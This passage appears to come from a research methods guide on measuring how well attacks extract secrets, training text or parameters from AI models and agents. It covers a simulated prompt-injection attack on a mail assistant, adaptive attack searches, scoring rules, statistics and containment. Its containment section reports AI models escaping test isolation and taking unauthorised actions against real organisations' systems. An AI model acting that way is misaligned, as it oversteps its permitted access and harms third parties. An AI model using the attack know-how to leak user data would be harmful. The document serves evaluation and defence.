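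Choosing the best of many attempts tends to pick out lucky ones, so Zhang and Yang ran each search scenario another 20 times after every search. For the fourth row, they also gave the adapting model guidance drawn from the most successful attacks in the test scenarios, which raised the result from 17.6% to 32.4%. The higher figure may be somewhat too high, because they had used the same scenarios to help select the guidance.

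The search also requires a well-equipped attacker. Each of its ten rounds has 30 runs plus 10 more, for a total of 400 conversations per scenario, all against the same defender the attacker will later face. The mail-assistant attacker could do this only by practising on their own copy of the product. The researchers struggled to find a more effective attack against the last defence in the table, though a different search might find one.

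### Fixing versions and settings

Small differences in settings can change the result, so researchers keep the settings constant and record them. Lan and colleagues froze the model's parameters, limited its output to 512 tokens and cut each part of the web page to 500 characters. A hidden instruction longer than 500 characters would have been cut off, and a lower output limit might have left no room for several requests.

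Outsiders can control much less when they test a commercial model. Schwarz used the providers' default settings and gave the dates of the tests, 20 August to 10 September 2025. Testers still have to choose settings for an open model. When Qwen's recommended settings led to repeated tool calls, Zhang and Yang added a penalty for repetition. This probably made the agent work better, but a product that uses the recommended settings might behave differently.

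Restoring the starting state before every run also erases the assistant's memories of earlier runs, whereas a real assistant may accumulate memories over months. If an attacker can plant something on Monday and use it on Friday, a single run has to cover the whole week.

### Containment

A simulated attack shouldn't be able to reach anyone outside the simulation. The basic precaution is an isolated network where the assistant can contact only the researchers' own machines. Passwords and keys in the simulation shouldn't work on any real system. E-mail addresses can use domain names that internet standards reserve for testing, so that a message that escapes the network won't reach anyone. However, an address ending in ".test" may lead a model to treat the simulation as an exercise.

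Containment can also distort the result, because a network that blocks the assistant's message to the attacker stops the attack with a safeguard the product may not have. It is better to divert the message to a collector that accepts every message without forwarding it. The researchers can then simulate the product's own allow-list, if it has one, separately.

They also need stop rules, which specify in advance what will end the test, such as an attempt to contact an unlisted address or the appearance of a real person's data. These rules work only if a person or program reads the logs as they come in.

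In 2026, AI developers' own tests reached real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models bypassed the isolation of internal tests and compromised another company's systems.

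Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, so telling a model it is offline does not replace checking the network. The company concludes that it should have checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the logs in real time. It found the incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 runs, and the earliest dated from April. To measure what the models could do, it had also run them without the safeguards around its public products, which it says is safe only with proper containment. An extraction test with the filters switched off needs proper containment too.

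Researchers sometimes want live internet access to make a test more realistic, but this carries its own risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model deliberately given access took unauthorised actions online. Live access would add little to the mail assistant test, since the mailbox, the attacker and the collector can all run on one machine.

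Anthropic also thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were part of the test. Researchers can safely give that information to the attacking agent. Giving it to the assistant under attack would reveal to it that it is in a test, and it may then guard the account number more or less carefully than it would for a real user.

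## Deciding what counts as a successful extraction

Researchers need a rule for deciding, from logs of what the assistant wrote and sent, which runs count as extractions. For the mail assistant, the threat model implies that a run succeeds if the complete and correct account number reaches an address the attacker controls. Other targets need other rules, and switching between two reasonable-sounding rules can change the measured rate tenfold. Researchers should therefore choose both the rule and the threat model before the runs.

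### A test for each kind of target

Extraction of a planted secret succeeds only if the attacker gets an exact match. If one digit of the account number is wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, they still have 72 other numbers to try. Only the digits have to match, so the scoring software should ignore spaces and hyphens, and should join a number that the assistant sends in pieces.

Real personal data needs two figures, because a model may output false details along with true ones. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, trained existing language models further on 10,000 messages from the e-mail archive of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. They then tried to recover e-mail addresses and phone numbers from those messages. If $T$ is the set of true items and $O$ the set of items in the model's output, their two measures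 are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|O \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|O \cap T|}{|O|}$$

Suppose the messages contain 100 addresses and the model outputs 200, of which 40 are real. Recall is 40% and precision is 20%, so four fifths of the attacker's list is invented, and the attacker may not be able to tell which addresses are real. Both measures pool results across all prompts, so a real address counts even if the model gave it in response to a prompt about someone else's message. Pooling suits an attacker who is collecting addresses for spam, but not one who wants a particular person's phone number.

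When an attack targets a model's parameters, researchers running a simulation can compare the attacker's estimate $\hat{W}$ with the true values $W$, for example by computing the relative error $\lVert \hat{W} - W \rVert / \lVert W \rVert$. Guessing zero for every parameter gives an error of exactly 1, so only errors well below 1 are meaningful evidence of extraction. Reordering a network's internal units along with their connections doesn't change its outputs, so researchers should match the order of the units in $\hat{W}$ and $W$ before computing the error. They should also report what share of the model's parameters the estimate covers.

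The test of a copied model is how often its answers match the target's, whether or not they are correct. If the target and the copy each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they could agree on all 100 by giving the same wrong answers to the other 20, or on only 60 by missing different questions. In the second case, the "copy" may just be another competent model. Testers can compare it with a similar model trained without the target's answers. If the copy agrees with the target no more often than that model does, there is little evidence of copying. Shared mistakes are especially good evidence because there are usually many ways to get a question wrong.

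### Measuring how much of a book came out

Training text is harder to score because models often reproduce it with small changes. The usual test, which More and colleagues also used, requires an exact match over 50 tokens, or about 38 words, so an output missing one full stop fails. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* where the exact continuation had no measurable probability, but a version with a single edit had a probability of about 78%.

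In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from commercial chat models, so they needed a measure for much longer outputs. They compared everything the model wrote with the text of the book. After standardizing capitals, quotation marks and similar details, they split both texts into words and found the longest run of words the two shared. Repeating the search in the text before and after that run produced an ordered list of matching blocks.

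Next they merge neighbouring blocks. Two blocks become one if the gap between them is short in both texts and about equally long in each, so that the merged block covers corresponding parts of the book and the output. Blocks that are still too short are discarded. The researchers merge and discard twice:

| | Longest gap merged | Largest difference between the gaps | Shortest block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
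| First pass | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second pass | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

The first pass repairs small breaks, such as those from altered punctuation, and removes short matches that may be coincidental. Otherwise, the looser second merge might join these matches into what looks like a long passage. The length of a merged block includes only the matching words, not those in the gaps. In one example from *Frankenstein*, six blocks merge into one that spans 150 words of the book, of which 141 match.

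The final score, near-verbatim recall, is the number of words in the remaining blocks divided by the length of the book:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Suppose the second merge leaves three separate blocks of 150, 90 and 400 words from an 80,000-word book. The 90-word block is below the minimum, so only the other 550 words count, or about 0.7% of the book. If the 90-word block had been close enough to the 150-word block to merge with it, all 640 words would have counted, or 0.8%.

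The usual 50-token test would accept an exact 90-word passage, which is roughly 120 tokens. It would reject a 400-word passage with a small change in every sentence, which the block measure would probably accept. The 50-token test also gives the percentage of sampled passages that the model can reproduce when shown the text just before them, whereas near-verbatim recall gives the percentage of one book that came out in long pieces. A low recall can still be a lot of text, since 1% of a long novel may be 3,000 words.

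Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose strict settings, although they found that looser ones would also have been reasonable. Their measure can miss passages that the model reproduces out of order, and it counts a repeated passage only once. The paper gives 95.8% in the main text and 92.3% in an appendix for the same book and model, so the measure may not be precise to a tenth of a percent.

The minimum length set for a matching run greatly affects how much text counts as extracted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) counts a word of a book as covered if it falls in any matching run of at least five words, across 100 outputs for each excerpt. When commercial models were trained further on one author's books and tested on other authors' books, coverage averaged 48.5%. But only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of a book, were in runs of 50 words or more.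 Before this extra training, GPT-4o scored 7.4% with a longest run of 26 words, so a 100-word minimum would presumably have given it zero.

### From a long match to the training data

To call a passage extracted training text, researchers have to show that it was in the training data. With an open model such as Pythia, they can look it up. Ahmed and colleagues could not do this for commercial models, so they inferred it from the match between the output and the original text. They argue that a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage nearly word for word unless it has memorised it, and it can only memorise what was in its training data.

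This argument is strong when the text is a novel, but it depends on the text's predictability as well as its length. If a model that had never seen a passage had a 50% chance of guessing each next word, it would get 100 words in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 90% per word, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and at 99%, more than a third of the time. Prose fiction is much less predictable than 99% per word, but a multiplication table may be that predictable.

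Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model's ability to complete a text word for word shows that it was trained on that text. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected training sequences that the models could complete exactly, usually giving 25 tokens and asking for the next 25. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also removed text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the surviving completions came from near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting.

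These continuations were much shorter than 100 words, so the result is weak evidence that a model could produce pages of an unseen novel. It does weaken the claim that this exact passage was in the training data, since the model may have learned it from a slightly different copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore call a correct continuation a "completion", and call it extraction only when someone has also verified that the text was in the training data.

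To check for guessing, Ahmed and colleagues tested all four models on a novel published in July 2025, after their training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening, so the researchers didn't apply the long-match measure, and the control can't be used to estimate how often that measure gives false positives. All four models also failed this first step on *The Duchess War*, an older novel in a collection of books that developers have often used for training. Failing the step is therefore weak evidence that a book is absent from the training data.

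Scoring the output against the wrong book is a control that does test the measure. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues compared their test books with unrelated books and with the outputs for those books, and found chance matches well below their results. This control is particularly important when the minimum match is five words, because any two novels will share many phrases of that length.

The model may also have learned the passage from a quotation elsewhere, in which case the training data need not have included the whole book. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totalling over 8 trillion tokens, for the runs of words that their models had produced. About 61% of the runs, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection, while 80 of the 81 test books were in known collections of pirated books. They call this strong circumstantial evidence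 that the models trained on complete copies. But they searched for exact matches, which would miss a quotation with different punctuation, and no collection covers the whole web. Ahmed and colleagues more cautiously claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data, except for four books that came out almost whole. A product that can search the web may also fetch a passage during the test, so researchers should switch search off or check the logs to see whether it did.

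Finally, the matching text may have come from the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues limited this possibility in their main runs by supplying only a short opening, usually a sentence or two. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues prompted with plot summaries, which often contain phrases from the book, so before counting they removed any stretch of output that overlapped with the prompt.

### Matching by meaning

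All of these measures compare words. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing words misses most of the leakage when the protected information is a company's collection of training exercises, which is valuable because other developers could train on it. They mainly studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the 939,000 examples used in one late stage of its training. They had the model generate text resembling those examples, then looked for the real example closest to each output.

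Barbero and colleagues measured closeness in two ways. For string similarity, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1. They counted a score above 0.9 as a match. They also used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and set the threshold at 0.95. Hardly any outputs passed the string test, and they estimate that such tests undercount the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

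In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the right answer but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The string score was 0.70 and the embedding score was 0.99. The change would barely matter to someone who wanted to train another model on the question.

Other matches are more doubtful. In one, the model wrote a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the closest training example, Emily is 55 inches tall and has a sister instead of a brother, so the answer is different. The pair scores 0.95, and Barbero and colleagues count it as memorised. The two problems are nearly interchangeable as training material. But if the 54 were part of a medical record or an account number, the attacker would have the wrong information.

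Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by reading examples at different scores. They report no comparison with a similar model that had never seen the exercises, so it is unclear how many matches occur because school math problems resemble one another. A model that had never seen the exercises would probably also write problems about children growing a few inches, and its score would be the natural baseline.

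They also trained a new model on about 930,000 of the generated examples. On most benchmarks it did about as well as a model trained on the originals, but it scored clearly lower on a test of following instructions (50% against 66%). This is good evidence that the generated text is useful to a competitor, although the researchers had used another model, Gemini 2.5, to filter and process it. The result doesn't show that the text was copied, because newly invented exercises of the same kind might have worked just as well.

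### False successes and their controls

A model under attack may invent an account number to satisfy the request. A rule that accepts any eight-digit number would record this as a leak, and so might a human reader. The negative control, which has no planted number, catches this error because any leak recorded there is false. If each run has its own planted number, researchers can also score each run against the numbers from all the others, which requires no extra runs. With 1,000 runs, this gives 999,000 comparisons. If each run outputs one random eight-digit number, about 0.01 accidental matches are expected, so even a handful would suggest a fault in the software or in how the researchers generated the numbers.

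When a language model judges the runs, as in Zhang and Yang's simulation, its errors can swamp a rare event. If $p$ is the true leak rate, $s$ the share of real leaks that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{recorded rate} = p\,s + (1 - p)\,f$$

Suppose that 1% of runs leak and the judge catches all of them, but also flags 1.5% of the safe runs. The recorded leak rate is then about 2.5%, and about 60% of the recorded leaks are false. Even if nothing leaked, the recorded rate would be 1.5%, which would appear to confirm a claim of "at least 1%". The 98.5% agreement with human annotators that Zhang and Yang report is easily enough for measuring leak rates of 30% or 40%, but would not be enough for a rate near 1%.

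Running the judge on transcripts from runs without the secret gives an estimate of $f$. In 200 such runs, a judge with this error rate would raise about three false alarms. If leaks are rare, a person can also read every transcript the judge flags. Finding the leaks it misses requires reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts or testing the judge on transcripts with known leaks, including some in which the assistant paraphrases the secret.

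The attacker may also report something true that was available without the attack. The user's account number might be printed on every invoice they send, and anyone who knows a company's address format can work out an employee's e-mail address from their name. To control for this, researchers can use an attacker with the same prior knowledge but no access to the target, such as a separate model that receives the public documents and tries to guess the secret. For personal data in training text, they can put the same prompts to a model that has not trained on that text, and count only what the target reveals beyond what that model produces. For parameters, they can compare the estimate with any public model from which the target was built. If a company made only small adjustments to an open-weight model, an attacker can get parameters very close to the company's by downloading the original.

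## Measuring a chain of steps

Once researchers have a rule for scoring whole runs, they can calculate the end-to-end success rate, the share of all runs in which the attacker gets the account number. They can also use the logs to calculate a success rate for each step, as the share of runs that pass it among those that reached it. Suppose that in 1,000 invented runs of the mail-assistant attack, the assistant reads the attacker's message in 900, engages with it in 540, retrieves the account number in 270 and sends it to the attacker in 216. The step success rates are then 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. If $S_i$ means that the run passes step $i$, the end-to-end rate is

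$$P(\text{success}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\,P(S_4 \mid S_1, S_2, S_3)$$

or 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.216. The intermediate counts cancel and leave 216 out of 1,000, so this involves no assumption about the assistant.

Step rates show where the attack fails and help in comparing defences, though they add nothing to the end-to-end figure when both come from the same runs. A filter that halves the last rate reduces the total by as much as one that halves the first, provided the other rates stay the same.

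### Steps tested separately

Directly measuring the success rate of an attack that works once in 10,000 runs takes tens of thousands of runs. If the attack has four steps that each succeed one time in ten, a few hundred runs per step are enough. Researchers therefore sometimes measure each step separately, starting the assistant from a prepared state, such as one where it has already engaged with the message, and multiply the success rates. The product is only an estimate, because the prepared state may differ from the states that real runs reach.

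*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of this called the milestone method, which evaluators use to estimate how often an AI agent completes a long task. The method gave less noisy estimates than running the whole task, but it underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. One is that the agent has to pass every step. The mail assistant, for example, can leak the account number without searching the mailbox if the user has just asked for it, because the number is already in the conversation.

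Hidden causes that affect several steps are another source of error. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give an extreme case in which a hidden condition decides whether every step succeeds or every step fails. If the condition holds 10% of the time, two steps tested separately each succeed in 10% of runs. Multiplying those rates gives 1%, but the whole attack succeeds 10% of the time. For the mail assistant, the condition might be an operator instruction to be as obliging as possible.

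Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps can also overestimate how often the whole attack succeeds. Suppose half the test messages are short and always get past the filter, but are too vague to make the assistant retrieve anything. The other half are long and would make it retrieve something, but never get past the filter. Each step has a 50% success rate when tested separately, so the product is 25%, but the whole attack never succeeds. Running at least some attacks from start to finish is the obvious check, though it will detect only large errors if success is very rare.

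### Agents that try again

In a strict chain, the end-to-end success rate can't be higher than the rate for any single step. But the software around an agent often prompts it to retry after a failure. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless tasks, such as finding a file or making a bank transfer, to small open models from the Llama-3 and Mistral families. Some had extra training, using the StruQ and SecAlign methods, to resist instructions hidden in what they read. Each run was limited to ten steps.

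| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Mistral with SecAlign completed 1.0% of its tasks and Llama-3 with StruQ completed 80.4%, although their first actions alone would suggest that Mistral was the more useful of the two. These results support Li and Zhao's objection to the common practice of testing such defences on single exchanges. Li and Zhao also argue that retries mostly repeat the same failure. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, but Llama-3 with StruQ must have recovered from a bad first action in at least 57.7% of its tasks.

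The completion rates may be too high. In every row, completed tasks and time-outs add up to 100%, so either no agent ever gave a wrong final answer or Li and Zhao counted any final answer as completion. The second explanation seems more likely.

These were ordinary tasks, but the early steps of an attack can be just as poor a guide to its outcome. In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that agents often assembled a chain of actions without completing its harmful last step.

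If the assistant can repeat a step, researchers can replace the step's single-attempt success rate with the probability that the step eventually succeeds. Suppose each attempt to retrieve the account number succeeds half the time, and the assistant tries again after half of its failures. The step then eventually succeeds with probability 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.67, which raises the end-to-end rate from 0.216 to 0.288.

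*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) extends this to agents that can move between many states. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. In 2,500 randomly generated chains, its formula for eventual success agreed with simulation to within 5 percentage points. This confirms the formula, but testing whether real agents behave like such a chain requires logs from those agents. They might not, because an assistant that can see its own earlier refusal in the conversation may well be more likely to refuse again.

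### When the attacker tries again

If the attacker makes five independent attempts, each with a success probability of 0.216, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.216)⁵, or about 0.70. But 0.216 may be an average over mailboxes with different success rates. Suppose 21.6% of mailboxes always yield the account number, perhaps because of how their users have set up the assistant, and the rest never do. The success rate after five attempts on the same mailbox is then still 0.216.

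One run per mailbox can't distinguish these cases, since both give about 216 successes in 1,000. Repeated runs on each mailbox can. With 100 mailboxes and five runs on each, the expected results are:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes, if all have the same rate | 30 | 41 | 22 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Mailboxes, if each always or never yields | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

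Real results will probably fall somewhere in between. If target $t$ yields with probability $p_t$ on each attempt, the share of targets that yield at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - \text{average of } (1 - p_t)^n$$

where the average is over all targets. For example, if half the mailboxes yield 40% of the time and the other half 3.2% of the time, the average rate is again 21.6%, but five attempts succeed against only about 54% of mailboxes. Calculating the effect of retries from the average rate gives 70%, and this shortcut can never give too low a figure, only one that is right or too high.

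For training text, researchers can often calculate each target's rate without repeated runs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, multiplied the probabilities that a model gave to the successive tokens of a passage. The result, $p_z$, is the probability that the model produces the whole passage in one attempt. To get the passage at least once with probability $p$, an attacker needs

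$$n \geq \frac{\log(1 - p)}{\log(1 - p_z)}$$

attempts. One passage had a $p_z$ of 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average, or 17 for a 95% chance. The usual test for memorised text has the model pick its most probable token every time. It missed this passage completely, because the model ranked one of the correct tokens second.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed rates matched the predicted rates. It is safe to assume the continuations are independent here because the software draws each one afresh from the same prompt, but the assumption is less safe for repeated messages to a live assistant.

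Retries also help only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) similarly splits a problem-solving agent's success rate into the probability that a correct answer appears during the run and the probability that the agent then submits it. An attacker whose retries return the user's account number once and a supplier's twice has the right number but may pick the wrong one. Hayes and colleagues point out, however, that attackers can check many secrets, such as credit card numbers, by other means.

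### Few runs, or no successes

Four successes in 20 runs is a rate of 20%, but the exact 95% interval is about 6% to 44%. "Exact" means the calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in independent runs, instead of a bell-curve approximation that works badly when successes are few. The lower end is the success rate at which four or more successes in 20 runs would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would. With 216 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 19% to 24%.

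If no run succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would occur 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, zero successes in 100 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, or about 295 successes in 10,000 comparable attempts. The two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.6%, because the error allowed on that side is 2.5% instead of 5%.

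The claim about the mail assistant was that the attack succeeds in at least 1% of runs. Researchers need 299 runs without a success to reject it at 95% confidence. Confirming it takes more runs. Two successes in 100 runs is twice the required rate, but the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 7%, which includes rates below 1%. In 1,000 runs, 18 successes would put the whole interval above 1%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the attack always succeeds or always fails on a given mailbox, ten runs on that mailbox provide no more information than one run. A hundred failures spread over ten mailboxes would then count as ten, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 3%.

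Failures on separate steps can seem to support a much lower limit on the success rate for the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test in which a model failed all ten attempts at each of four steps, starting each step from a prepared state. Forty failures at the whole task would have been consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. If the step success rates can be multiplied together, the same number of failures spread evenly over the four steps limits the whole-task rate to 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

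The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that a step's success rate from the prepared state is at least as high as its rate in a real run, whatever happened earlier in that run. The test can't check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if steps can depend on each other arbitrarily, testing them separately is no better than testing the whole chain.

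They also used the 40 failures to calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the steps it has passed, the limit is only 10. The difference is large because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs only four in total.

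Researchers who reset the mail assistant before every run are testing the case where a failed attack has no lasting effect. If the real product still treats the attacker as a trusted sender after a failed attempt, the attacker's next message may start partway through the chain, so even many failed attacks in simulation would be weak evidence of safety.

### Forecasting rare successes

An upper bound of 3% is not much use to a company whose assistant handles millions of messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast how likely a rare behaviour is at that scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the behaviour, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. A query can have a measurable elicitation probability even if the behaviour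 never appears in the test.

Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability at or above it. Jones and colleagues convert $Q(n)$ to a score, $-\log(-\log Q(n))$, and assume that for rare queries this score rises linearly with $\log n$. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. A straight line means this number falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is about one in 460 for the top query in 10,000, and one in 60 for the top query in 100,000.

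The method was tested mainly on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

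The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, though someone attacking a mail assistant may well do so. The forecasts can also be sensitive to which ten queries happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) studies forecasts of the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts and finds that standard fitting methods are less accurate with little data.

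Applying the method to a multi-step attack would also take a lot of computation. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was one fixed sentence, so researchers could compute its probability with a single pass through the model. A multi-step attack can succeed in many different ways, so they would have to run it repeatedly for each query. In a smaller experiment where any reply containing a key term counted, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. Doing the same for a multi-step attack would take at least a million full runs. The forecasts in that experiment were good, with an average error of about a factor of 1.5.

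### Choosing the best attack

Researchers usually try many versions of an attack and report the one that worked best. Suppose they test 50 versions, 20 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 5%. More often than not, at least one version will succeed four or more times, and the researchers could report a 20% success rate for an attack that is no better than the others. If they reran that version, as Zhang and Yang did with theirs, it would probably succeed about once in the next 20 runs.

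New runs on the same mailboxes correct only for luck. The search may also have found a version that suits those mailboxes, so the final test should use mailboxes that were not used in the search. *AI Agents That Matter* makes a similar point about agent benchmarks, where developers can unintentionally take shortcuts if they don't hold back suitable test cases.

The choice of test cases can also distort a comparison between defences. After trying 1,000 prompts on six models, Li and Zhao selected 350 for a closer test of security. These included 160 attacks that undefended models had refused and defended models had carried out. Of the attacks in this set, undefended Llama-3 refused 82.7% and the StruQ version 37.4%. Selecting prompts this way would produce a gap even if the two models refused equally often overall. Li and Zhao acknowledge that they built the set to show what kinds of failure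 occur, not to estimate how well the defences perform. This selection makes it hard to accept their broader claim that defence training makes models less secure.

### Reporting the rate and the cost

The 500 runs in the example where all mailboxes have the same rate could be reported in several ways. The average success rate is 21.6%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker with one attempt. About 70% of mailboxes leak at least once, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can make five attempts on each mailbox. The attack succeeds in 80% of runs on the worst mailbox, but this figure results from picking the most extreme of 100 mailboxes and is almost no help in estimating the risk to any particular user. A single successful transcript, which is often what gets published, shows only that the attack can work.

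Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each run cost a hypothetical $0.50 and 21.6% of runs succeeded, each success would cost about $2.30. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that evaluations should report costs in dollars, and for an attack this should include the cost of developing it. An attacker who spent 400 runs on development, as many as Zhang and Yang's search used per scenario, and then made 100 attempts with the same success rate would use about 23 runs per success, at a cost of nearly $12.

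This average is useful for an attacker who will take anyone's account number. But if the attack always works on some mailboxes and never works on others, an attacker who wants one particular user's number will either get it for $0.50 or fail no matter how much they spend.

A success rate also depends on the limits set for each run. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on computing changes the measured ability of AI agents, including the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Researchers should therefore report the limits on steps, tokens and time along with the rate. In Li and Zhao's experiment, the agents had reached the ten-step limit on every task they failed to complete, so a higher limit might have changed the results.

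## Using a small open model as a stand-in

Measuring a multi-step attack can take thousands of runs, which is expensive on a commercial model and likely to attract its operator's attention. Researchers therefore often attack a stand-in, usually an open-weight model small enough for their own hardware. The results apply only to the stand-in unless there is also evidence that the commercial model responds to the attack in similar ways.

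### What researchers gain

For attacks that extract training text, the best stand-ins are models such as Pythia and OLMo, because researchers can look up how many times a passage appeared in the training data. They can't do this for many open-weight models. For example, according to a list by Evertz and colleagues, Meta disclosed only that it trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens of publicly available text, with no breakdown by source.

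Researchers can read any open-weight model's output probabilities, so they can calculate, without sending several thousand requests, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will complete a passage.

Researchers also control the model's settings and version. Repeating a test takes only computing time, so a small team can run a search with hundreds of conversations per scenario without burdening a service that other people use.

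### What may differ

The stand-in is usually smaller than the target and differs in its training data, architecture and other development choices. Its developers may also have trained it to refuse different requests.

Researchers often add another difference by quantizing the model, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 at 4 bits, so the smaller version fits on an ordinary graphics card. The rounding changes the model's behaviour slightly, or a lot if only 2 or 3 bits remain.

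Any of these differences could push the result for the mail assistant in either direction:

| Difference | The attack may look easier on the stand-in | The attack may look harder on the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Size | It is worse at recognising a suspicious request | It fails to find or send the account number |
| Training recipe | It has learned to follow any instruction it reads | It has had little training in using tools |
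| Safety training | It refuses less | It refuses more, including harmless requests |
| Quantization | Rounding weakens its refusals | Rounding causes errors in its tool calls |
| Context length | The operator's instructions get cut off | The attacker's message gets cut off |
| Surrounding safeguards | It has no filters or monitoring | It lacks tools that would give the attacker another route |

If a model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, is too short, the model can fail a task however good its judgement is. Of the 15 papers on finding security flaws in program code that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. About half of the functions in three standard collections of flawed code are longer than that, so such a model might never receive the line with the flaw.

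### Changing the model and changing the procedure

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a framework for judging substitutions like these. They start from an ideal experiment that nobody can afford, in which researchers train the full-sized model many times with and without some change. If $\psi$ is the training recipe, $a$ the change and $y$ the outcome, the effect of the change is

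$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training runs and $\emptyset$ means no change. For example, $a$ might be adding a customer's e-mail to the training data, and $y$ the model's probability of reproducing the account number in it. If that probability averages 3% with the e-mail and 0.1% without, the effect is 2.9 percentage points.

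Researchers who experiment on a smaller model replace the recipe $\psi$ with $\psi'$ and assume that $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$. This mainly threatens external validity, which is whether a result holds for systems other than the one tested. Researchers who keep the model but use a procedure $a'$ that needs fewer resources assume that $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a', y; \psi)$. This mainly threatens construct validity, which is whether the experiment measures what the claim is about.

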